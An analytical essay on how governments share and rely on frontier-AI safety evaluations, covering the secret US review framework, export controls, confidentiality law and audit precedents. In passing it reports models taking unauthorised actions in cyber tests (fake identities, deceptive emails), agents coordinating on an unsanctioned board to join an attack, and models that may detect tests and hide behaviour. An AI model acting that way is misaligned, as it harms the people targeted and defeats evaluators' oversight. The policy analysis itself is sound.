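The same order directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and the developer and the government choose together which partners get early access. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence, so a company can legally release a model without taking part.

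The threshold for covering a model is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the order does not classify the framework. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to describe it. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The non-profit Protect Democracy quotes the remark in its *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit to obtain the framework's text. On 4 August, officials went over the framework with companies at the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details.

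Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they describe a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The last two terms are not clearly defined, and open models are exempt. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) adds that companies should submit nearly finished models. The government will hold them in high-security environments and log who uses them, and officials from several agencies will review the models.

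The framework still appears to be unpublished in early December. Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government released 132 pages in mid-September, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October the government refused to release the framework itself. It withheld all 30 relevant records it had found, which total 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access, so a foreign government can't find out whether any of those partners is foreign.

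The government's main stated reason for the refusal is that disclosure could do "grave damage to national security". It also cites a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, the privacy of internal advice and, for the partner lists, commercial confidentiality. The national security claim is odd, because that exemption covers only classified information and the official in August had described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, which US rules allow in some circumstances. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

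The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for the benchmark than for the seven-page procedure, particularly because the companies under review have already read the procedure. Benchmark tasks have to stay private like other test questions, and a developer that knew the threshold could stop just short of it. Publishing tasks based on software flaws that only the NSA knows about would also show attackers where to look. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also says that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable.

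Critics with quite different politics have attacked the White House's decision not to publish its framework for evaluating AI models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, as saying, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who dislikes heavy regulation, fears a disguised licensing system more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration proposed. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from left and right wants the framework published, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

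### What a pass would tell a regulator abroad

Suppose Northfield tells officials in Oslo that its model has passed the American review. That would overstate the result, because under the order the NSA's director only decides whether a model is covered. A model might fall outside the review because it is bad at hacking. Or it might be good enough at hacking to be covered, spend 30 days with the government and then go on sale because nobody has the power under the order to stop it. Northfield could call either outcome a successful review. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so officials in Oslo could not learn from either outcome whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

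Even if the review did have a pass mark, its value would depend on how hard the test was. Suppose Norwegian officials think that one in five models of this kind could do serious harm. If the review passes 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones, a pass lowers the chance that this model is dangerous from 20% to about 3%. If it passes 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones, the chance falls only to about 17%. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* points out that the White House has not disclosed the thresholds, the testing method or the reporting procedures, so the officials can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

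They could still make modest use of the result. They could ask the US government to confirm that the review took place and which version it covered, and ask Northfield what it changed afterwards, although the nondisclosure terms may prevent it from answering. If the US released at least the outcomes, they could also compare American results with British tests of the same models over several years to learn how strict the American review tends to be.

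None of this would justify accepting the review in place of a test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) discusses how to strengthen the order and warns Americans against relying entirely on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence. A Norwegian official has even less basis for such faith than Americans do, with no vote in US elections and no obvious way to question the NSA.

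### The June export controls and foreign testers

On 12 June, ten days after the order, BIS restricted foreign access to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It used a private "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a control applies to it. ChinaTalk, a technology policy publication, reports that a worry about someone getting around the safeguards and a phone call from Amazon's Andy Jassy apparently prompted the letter. BIS told Anthropic to deny the models to foreign nationals, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. Protect Democracy says this led to a worldwide suspension of public access within ninety minutes.

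Mythos 5 returned first to a limited group of trusted partners, whose names and selection criteria remain secret. BIS lifted all the controls on 30 June.

The letter's legal basis was shaky. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the deemed-export rules are a strained fit, partly because BIS itself has said that potential access to outputs that don't exist yet is not a release of technology. A control category for model weights would have been a more direct route, but it belonged to a Biden-era rule that BIS rescinded in May 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that rule would have regulated the storage of advanced weights in every country. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the letter "standardless" and said it rested on contested technical facts. Access still ended the same day, and a foreign institute halfway through a test could hardly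 wait for a court to decide whether BIS had been right.

American law treats nearly everyone at the UK's AI Security Institute as a foreign national, so between 12 and 30 June they presumably couldn't use either model without the US government's permission. In July, after the controls ended, the institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access and key safeguards off. Nolan reports that the model took 17 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Behaviour in the tests included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Regulators in many countries would want to know this, and they might not have learned it that summer if the controls had stayed in place.

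If a control lasted longer, a foreign institute could ask for a licence. The British institute would probably get one, since American companies have given it early access for years, but Kenya's testers would have less to offer in return. It is also unclear whether the unpublished framework lets a developer share a model with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). According to *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, the US government is already restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. A country that loses access to a model has to depend on American test results, which it may not get either.

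### Laws that require publication and laws that forbid it

In California, by contrast, SB 53 requires Northfield to publish its framework and transparency report. Northfield may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. A reader in Seoul might learn that Northfield had removed two pages on hacking tests for reasons of national security, and could ask about them. But Northfield decides what to redact, and the act gives foreign regulators no right to see the missing pages.

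California has stricter rules for reports that developers file in confidence. The public can't use the state's records law to obtain Northfield's incident reports or its summaries of risks from internal use. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the act does not mention foreign governments.

Confidentiality is the default under the EU's AI Act. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. These limits make it easier to get candid documents from companies. Northfield would write a much more cautious Model Report if it expected the AI Office to send copies to a dozen other governments.

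However, Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. No such arrangement for frontier models appears to exist yet.

Anyone negotiating an agreement to share evidence would have to account for the other side's freedom of information law. If the AI Office sent Northfield's report to an American agency, a journalist could request it, so the AI Office would want to know beforehand which exemption the agency would use to withhold it. Protect Democracy's lawsuit is partly reassuring, since the government has so far released nothing it considered sensitive, but a judge may still order it to release such material.

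### One Model Report in three versions

These rules may leave Northfield with three versions of the same Model Report. The table shows what each version might reveal about a hacking test.

| Version | What it reveals | Who has it | What a foreign regulator can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full** | Test conditions, all scores, sample transcripts, how the safeguards work | Northfield and the AI Office | Accept it in place of a domestic filing, if its own law allows |
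| **Redacted** | Test conditions and overall score, with transcripts and safeguards blacked out | Anyone Northfield gives it to | Rely on the visible facts and ask about the gaps |
| **Public summary** | That testers looked at hacking and Northfield judged the risk acceptable | Everyone | Learn that the report exists and ask for more |

Korean officials would normally need the full version to accept it in place of a Korean filing. A redacted version might be enough if the missing passages were irrelevant to Korean law, but officials can't judge that without seeing them, so they would need at least a description of each one. They could not even tell from the public summary whether the safeguards were on during the test.

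Article 78 binds the AI Office but not Northfield, so the simplest way for the Korean regulator to get the full report is to ask the company. The regulator would then want to be sure that its copy matched the AI Office's, which the AI Office could confirm without sending any of the report. Each side would run its copy through the same public formula, which turns a file into a short code called a cryptographic hash, and they would compare the results. Changing a single word produces a different hash, so matching hashes would show that Northfield had given both regulators the same report, though the report itself could still be misleading.

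### How the US and China fought over audit papers

Financial regulators have already had a long dispute over evidence that one country required and another wouldn't release. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the US, including firms based abroad. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers, which are the notes, calculations and copies of evidence behind the signed opinion. The opinion is a few pages long and doesn't show how carefully the auditor worked.

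Chinese law made audit working papers very hard for foreign regulators to obtain. Rules from 2009 required auditors to keep the papers in China and get approval before sending them abroad. The law on state secrets covered some of the contents, and a securities law revised in 2019 barred anyone from giving such documents to foreign regulators without official consent. An audit firm in Shanghai therefore broke American law if it refused an American regulator's request and Chinese law if it complied. In 2014 an American administrative judge ordered a six-month ban on the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks. They settled the next year for $500,000 each, before any ban took effect, and PCAOB inspectors still couldn't get the access they wanted.

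Congress then put pressure on the listed companies. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented about $310 million of sales. That December the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law. It required US regulators to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row, which Congress later cut to two. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that the Chinese authorities were blocking its inspections, which put roughly 200 companies at risk of losing their American listing.

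The two sides signed an access agreement on 26 August 2022. It let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors could see complete, unredacted audit papers, keep the information they needed and interview the auditors' staff. They could view some items, such as personal data, but not copy them. Two weeks earlier, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they were leaving the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have made the deal easier by removing some of the papers Beijing least wanted to show, although neither government gave that as the reason.

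More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn and reviewed eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. Later that year it fined PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong a total of $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests. By the end of 2024 the board had not renewed its finding that China was blocking its inspections. It can do so if access fails, which would restart the countdown to a trading ban.

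The seven deficient audits are a good reason not to take a signed AI audit at face value. The rest of the precedent is harder to apply to AI. American regulators gained access to the audit papers because Chinese companies badly wanted to stay listed in New York. The EU could make a comparable threat to an AI developer, since losing the European market would hurt, but Norway on its own could not. A developer could also leave the market, as PetroChina left the New York exchange. The audit papers also contained little that could help a terrorist, whereas a transcript of a model's instructions for culturing a pathogen is dangerous in itself.

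The US spent years telling China that inspectors must see the evidence behind a certificate, but it now runs an AI review whose criteria no foreign regulator can read. China's Data Security Law of 2021 still forbids organisations to give any data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval. This ban could cover a Chinese developer's test logs.

### Ways to share evidence without publishing it

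**Confidentiality agreements between regulators.** Two regulators can agree who may read a shared report, whether they may use it to fine the developer, and how they will answer requests from journalists. The US and EU drug regulators exchange unredacted inspection reports on such terms. This kind of agreement would satisfy Article 78 and deal with most worries about trade secrets. It wouldn't lift an export control, and classified results need a separate security agreement between governments. The receiving regulator also learns only what the sending one knew, so if Northfield had misled the AI Office, Seoul would receive the same misleading report with apparent official backing.

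Secure viewing lets inspectors read the evidence in a controlled room without taking copies, as PCAOB inspectors do with personal data. They can check that a score matches the logs, which a summary wouldn't let them do, but they can't rerun the analysis at home or show a puzzling transcript to a colleague. Seoul's hacking test produced 500 runs, and at ten minutes each an inspector would need 83 hours to read them all. In a two-day visit she would get through about a fifth, so it matters a great deal that she, not the developer, chooses which ones. If the material is under US export control and the room is in the US, a foreign inspector may still need a licence to enter the room.

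An **attested summary** is a signed statement of what the evidence contains, made by someone with full access to it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine what its agents had done. The two groups worked from about 1,300 transcripts and, according to Protect Democracy, concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Regulators in any country can use that account without seeing the transcripts, but they can't establish whether the transcripts were complete or whether the investigators left out something important.

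A summary is more useful if the foreign regulator writes the questions. Oslo could ask CAISI whether the safeguards were off, how many days the testers had, and whether any score crossed the limit in Northfield's own framework. Short signed answers would reveal little that could help an attacker, and Oslo could publish any refusal to answer. Oslo would still have to trust CAISI's competence and candour, but trusting it on specific facts that could later be shown to be false is safer than trusting it on a general verdict.

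The Paris Call's signatories promised to publish only non-sensitive findings, which requires nobody's permission. But suppose a developer publishes 18 of its 20 test results and withholds those on hacking and biological weapons. Readers can't tell whether it withheld them because the methods are dangerous to publish or because the scores were alarming, and the 18 good results don't help them decide.

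A developer's consent and a confidentiality agreement would probably be enough to share its secrets, with a hash to confirm that both regulators have the same file. Classified results will mostly reach other countries as signed answers, if at all. For a model under export control, the best remedy is a licence that BIS grants in advance to named foreign institutes. The institutes could then keep testing during a control like the one in June and compare their own results with the American ones.

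## What a regulator gains and loses by relying on a foreign evaluation

Suppose officials in Oslo obtain the full report of a British evaluation of Northfield's model, with the test conditions, scores and logs. They still have to decide whether Norway should test the model again. The argument for relying on the British work has four premises:

1. Testing the model again is expensive.
2. Few people can do it well.
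3. A second test would reveal little that the first one didn't.
4. The British evaluators are competent and honest.

If all four are true, Norway should use the report and spend its money on something else. Cost and scarcity alone don't justify skipping a repeat, because an expensive test is still worth buying if it is likely to reveal a serious danger. The decision depends mostly on how much a repeat would reveal and how far the officials can trust the report.

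### What repeating a test costs

Repeating a standard benchmark is cheap. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on shortening tests of AI agents, puts the cost of one run through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, at several hundred dollars. On a benchmark with longer tasks, running the most expensive model cost more than $2,200. A full government evaluation must cost far more, because it takes specialists, secure computers and weeks of work, but no government appears to have published the cost of one.

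Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that complying with regulation would cost a developer only a small fraction of what it spends on building a frontier model. That is probably right for the largest companies, and it weakens the claim that repeated tests would hold the industry back. But regulators have much smaller budgets than developers, and testing takes time. If ten countries tested a model one after another, each taking the 20 business days that the European code suggests, they would need 200 business days, and Northfield might have replaced the model by then. They could all test at once, but ten teams would then need help from the same few Northfield engineers.

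Getting access to a model can take longer than testing it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release. It got access to one of Anthropic's Mythos models five months after the company first announced Mythos, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

Evaluators are scarce, and even the EU's AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. Norway can't train a team in time for a model that comes out in February, so for now the shortage is a good reason to share results. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the UK institute and the AI Office agree on who evaluates which systems, which would free some of their staff to look at things nobody has tested. Over ten years, though, there is a serious worry that reliance could make the shortage worse, since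 nobody will train as an evaluator in a country that never commissions an evaluation.

### What a second look reveals

Norway could repeat the British test or have its own experts review the results. Medicines regulators often review results from tests they did not run, and they frequently disagree about them.

The US and the EU each have a scheme that speeds up work on promising drugs. *Considering Global Development* compares the two regulators' decisions on 176 requests that companies made to both, and finds that they agreed on 63.6%. The researchers also checked internal records for 58 products on which the regulators had disagreed, and found that the companies had submitted different data for only seven. For the other 51, the regulators had reached opposite decisions from the same data.

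Some of those disagreements had little to do with the science. In 13 cases the main reason was a difference in how the two schemes work, and in four it was a difference in the treatments available to patients in the two regions. So the study is good evidence that a second reader may decide differently, but weaker evidence that one catches mistakes.

*FDA first to global follow-on*, a study of cancer drugs that the US approved first, is similarly limited because it covers only drugs that other regulators later approved. In 19 of 28 European approvals, the regulator used the same main trials as the Americans but differed on at least one part of the analysis. Australia's regulator fully matched the American analysis in five of 18 cases. Those five reviews took a median of 394 days, compared with 382 for the rest. Evidently, agreeing with a foreign analysis does not save a regulator time unless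 it also stops redoing the work.

In at least one comparable AI case, the UK institute and Anthropic both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested in a cyber evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The training could have improved, or the models could have detected that they were being tested. The difference matters a great deal to a regulator because only better training would make the models safer in ordinary use. An official who read only one of the two accounts might not have known that the explanation was in doubt.

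Thurnherr and colleagues write that the British and European bodies could recognise each other's results or, where the method is uncertain, each interpret the results separately. Most methods for evaluating frontier AI are uncertain, so Norway should probably interpret foreign results itself by default. Interpreting results also takes far fewer resources than testing.

### When a second test is worth paying for

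A simple calculation shows when a new test is worth the money. The numbers are hypothetical because nobody has measured how often frontier evaluations miss things.

Let *p* be the chance that one evaluation misses a dangerous capability that the model really has. Let *r* be the correlation between the misses of two evaluations. At *r* = 0 their misses are unrelated, and at *r* = 1 the second evaluation misses whatever the first one missed. If both have the same *p*, the chance that both miss is

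*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

If two evaluations each have a 20% chance of missing a capability, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the chance that both miss it is 0.04 + 0.16*r*. That is 4% if the misses are uncorrelated, 12% at *r* = 0.5, and 20% at *r* = 1, the same as for one evaluation alone.

Suppose that before the British evaluation, Norwegian officials put the chance that Northfield's model could help a novice attack a power grid at 10%. The evaluation found no such ability, but it misses a fifth of dangerous models, so there is still roughly a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. If it is, Norway expects $100 million in damage that a warning would have prevented. A second test is therefore worth $100 million times 2% times the chance that it catches what the first missed.

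| Correlation (*r*) | Both tests miss | Second test catches what the first missed | Value of the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | $1.6 million |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | $800,000 |
| 0.95 | 19.2% | 4% | $80,000 |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | $0 |

Suppose a new evaluation with different methods costs $500,000 and has a correlation of 0.5 with the British one. It would be worth $800,000, so Norway should pay for it. The expense would be justified at any correlation below about 0.69. Rerunning the British test on the same tasks might cost only $20,000 and be worth $80,000, assuming a correlation of 0.95. After costs, Norway would gain $300,000 from the new evaluation and $60,000 from the rerun.

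A third test is harder to justify. If all three were unrelated, the first two would leave a 0.4% chance of an undetected danger, and a third would be worth $320,000, less than its price. For a model initially given a 1% chance of being dangerous, even an unrelated second test would be worth only $160,000. Norway should therefore pay for new tests on the few most capable models and rely on foreign reports for the others.

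The correlation between what two evaluations miss depends largely on the evaluators' choices. Two laboratories that use the same prompts, tools and grading software will tend to miss the same things. A model that recognises tests and hides its behaviour could fool both, so repeating a test for deception may add much less than repeating one for hacking skill. A second laboratory could make the correlation negative by deliberately looking where the first one didn't. It would need to know what the first one did, which is another reason for evaluators to publish their methods.

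The calculation leaves out false alarms, which could delay a useful model. It also leaves out the danger of the testing itself. In summer 2026, the UK AISI's *Incident Report* said that models had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's cyber tests.

Norway also counted only the damage to Norway. If the same flaw would cost ten countries $100 million each, a second test at *r* = 0.5 would be worth $8 million to them together. Ten separate evaluations would cost them $5 million, and much of that money would be spent finding the same things. It would be better to share the cost and results of two or three very different evaluations. This may be the best argument for recognition, because it lets governments spend the same money on tests that complement each other.

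### How far to trust a foreign evaluator

Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator trusts a foreign evaluation instead of checking for itself. The EU and the US have had an aviation safety agreement since May 2011. Under it, the EU's regulator, EASA, became progressively less involved in projects that its American counterpart, the FAA, had approved, according to the aviation news service AIN (2021). The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

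The FAA had more experience of certifying airliners than almost anyone, and Europe had good reasons to trust it. But where EASA relied on the FAA's work without checking it, EASA would miss any fault the FAA missed. After the crashes, EASA carried out its own assessment, which its director, Patrick Ky, described in an agency statement as "objective and independent". According to Travel Weekly, he also said that the agency would be more involved with safety-critical systems in future, and warned that this would delay certification. EASA kept working with the FAA and put its extra effort into the parts whose failure was most likely to kill people. A regulator of AI could do much the same by accepting foreign results on most subjects and running its own tests for risks involving weapons and critical infrastructure.

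Norway could build up trust by repeating some British evaluations and checking whether the results hold, but there are too few frontier models for this to work quickly. If Norway repeated ten evaluations and found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%. It would need about 30 clean repeats to bring that upper limit below 10%, and the UK institute has evaluated only a little over 30 models in total. For some time, trust will have to rest mainly on what evaluators publish about their methods. The American review is unpublished, so it offers little basis for such trust. Semafor points out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, though it also suspects that the US government doesn't yet have much of a method.

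### Which objections defeat which legal forms

Even if the four premises hold for a particular report, a country might have other reasons to refuse recognition. These reasons are strong objections to some legal forms of recognition and very weak objections to others.

| Objection | Reliance | Deemed compliance | Mutual recognition of testing bodies | Equivalence of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers pick lenient testers** | Survives | Survives if the country names the tester | Defeated unless developers disclose every test | Defeated if the foreign rule lets developers choose freely |
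| **Domestic skill declines** | Survives | Survives with some domestic testing | Survives with some domestic testing | Weakest, since the country may stop assessing models at all |
| **The evaluator belongs to a rival state** | Survives for facts that others can check | Defeated, except for some process rules | Defeated | Defeated |
| **Countries tolerate different risks** | Survives | Survives for test results, defeated for verdicts | Survives | Defeated |

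Suppose a mutual recognition agreement covers five laboratories, each with an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. A developer with a dangerous model could secretly hire all five and show regulators only a favourable report. The chance that at least one laboratory misses the danger is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five made the same mistakes, it would be 20%. Independent errors make a second test more useful to a regulator, but they also make it easier for a developer to get a favourable report if the developer decides which results to disclose.

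Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and compulsory disclosure of financial ties. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A public register of tests, with each entry made before the test begins, would deal most directly with developers who commission tests from several laboratories and submit only the most favourable report. Without such a register, a country should not agree to accept whichever approved report a developer brings. Even if a country refuses recognition, a developer can still launch first wherever the rules are weakest. Thurnherr and colleagues think fragmented national approaches carry a higher risk of this kind of arbitrage.

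A regulator that never tests anything will lose skill and eventually struggle to tell a good foreign report from a bad one. Christoph expects countries with industrial ambitions in AI to prefer domestic testing, even at higher cost, to build local ability. This is a reasonable choice for France or South Korea, which have institutes that can do the work. It is less persuasive for Sierra Leone, where the realistic alternative to a foreign evaluation is no evaluation.

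Reliance weakens a regulator's expertise the least, because someone in the accepting country still has to read each report and decide what it means. Under equivalence, officials have little reason to read the report. A country that wants the savings from a stronger form of recognition could keep its staff in practice by testing one or two models a year, perhaps in its own language or against the software its hospitals use.

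A regulator that relies on a foreign evaluation depends on another state, and recent British experience shows that this can be a risk even when that state is not a rival. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. The Financial Times called this a first for a major model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The administration has since reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI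 models* (2026).

The reversal makes it hard to say how much weight the episode deserves. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wrote in September that any British AI strategy which relies on the British government's own institute beyond the next two years "is unserious". The government replied that its institute had tested GPT-6 Astra ahead of release only the week before. Still, a country that relied on British evaluations would have learned that Washington could interrupt the supply with a phone call, and it should keep a second source if it can find one.

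A regulator that relies on a rival country's evaluations has to worry about whether they are honest, as well as whether the rival will keep supplying them. A rival government might approve a dangerous model because its own company made it, or keep quiet about an ability that it hopes to use. No sensible country would bind itself to accept a rival's certificates, but some of a rival's findings can still be relied on. If Chinese testers reported that a Chinese model could write dangerous attack code, other governments should take the report seriously, because the testers would have no obvious reason to invent it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) finds that product tests and safety thresholds suit groups of like-minded states, while the US and China could more plausibly share standards for processes, such as plans for responding to incidents.

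Two regulators can respect each other's competence and still reach different decisions about the same product because they tolerate different levels of risk. In 2021 the US approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and the EU rejected it. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* explains why they disagreed about the drug, whose trial results were inconsistent. The US regulator accepted that the drug reduced plaques in the brain, took this as a sign of likely benefit, and required further trials after approval. The EU regulator doubted the link between plaques and symptoms and worried about side effects.

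The same will happen with AI. Two governments can agree that a model solves 61% of a set of hacking tasks but disagree about whether that is acceptable. Under mutual recognition of testing bodies, this problem does not arise because the laboratory tests against the accepting country's own requirements. Under equivalence, the accepting country takes on the other country's tolerance of risk along with its rules, so it should do this only if it would have set roughly the same limit itself.

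### Countries that build models and countries that buy them

As a country that builds advanced AI, the US gains from recognition mainly through exports. If other countries accepted an American evaluation, American companies could sell in all of them after one round of tests. The US also wants foreigners to use its models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports an official's hopes for American open models, and Campus Technology describes a letter in which senators warned that unpredictable restrictions could push buyers towards Chinese alternatives. These aims conflict with the secrecy of the American review.

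Countries that buy AI from abroad have more to gain from seeing the evidence but less power to demand it. Germany is a rich country with a respected cyber agency, the BSI. Yet according to The Decoder, when Anthropic announced Mythos, the BSI discussed how the model worked but could not test it, while the UK institute already had. Claudia Plattner, who heads the BSI, said such tools raised questions with profound implications for national and European security and sovereignty. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that the brief American suspension of two Anthropic models in June confirmed European worries about dependence, and proposes a dedicated transatlantic forum to handle such disputes.

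The EU can at least bargain with access to its market. IAPP reports that before the EU's enforcement powers began, a Commission spokesman told reporters the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if needed. Britain's main asset is its skill in testing. Commenting on the Mythos 5.1 decision, Brundage called it a "worrying precedent" and said the UK institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex instead concluded that an institute which depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A legal duty would help Britain only if developers cared enough about British customers to comply. Norway has neither the EU's market nor Britain's testers, so it has the most to gain from a common report format that larger countries negotiate and everyone can read.

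Open-weight models change this balance because anyone can download and test them without permission from the developer or its government. A buying country that fears losing access could favour them, though it would have to accept that nobody can recall a dangerous one.

### Large and small developers

If five countries each made developers pay for a $500,000 evaluation, the total of $2.5 million would be about 0.125% of Northfield's annual revenue, but 12.5% for a developer with revenue of $20 million. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest post on the OECD's AI site, argues that standardised evaluations could lower both barriers for new companies and the cost of working across borders.

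Few companies that small can train a frontier model, and the revenue thresholds in California and New York would exempt them from most duties anyway. Anthropic has also proposed requiring tests only for the systems that use the most computing power. According to Plushcap's summary, Anthropic favours third-party testing partly because countries could coordinate through shared standards and mutual recognition agreements. Such coordination would benefit Anthropic commercially, since it sells in many countries and has plenty of experience with outside testers, but a smaller rival would save proportionally more from each test it didn't have to repeat.

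Small developers also worry about access to testing. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model to the American review, and that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". If other countries gave weight to the American review, these companies would face the same disadvantage in those markets. A country can avoid this by accepting equally good evidence from any qualified evaluator, which gives developers who can't get into the American review another way to show what their models can do.
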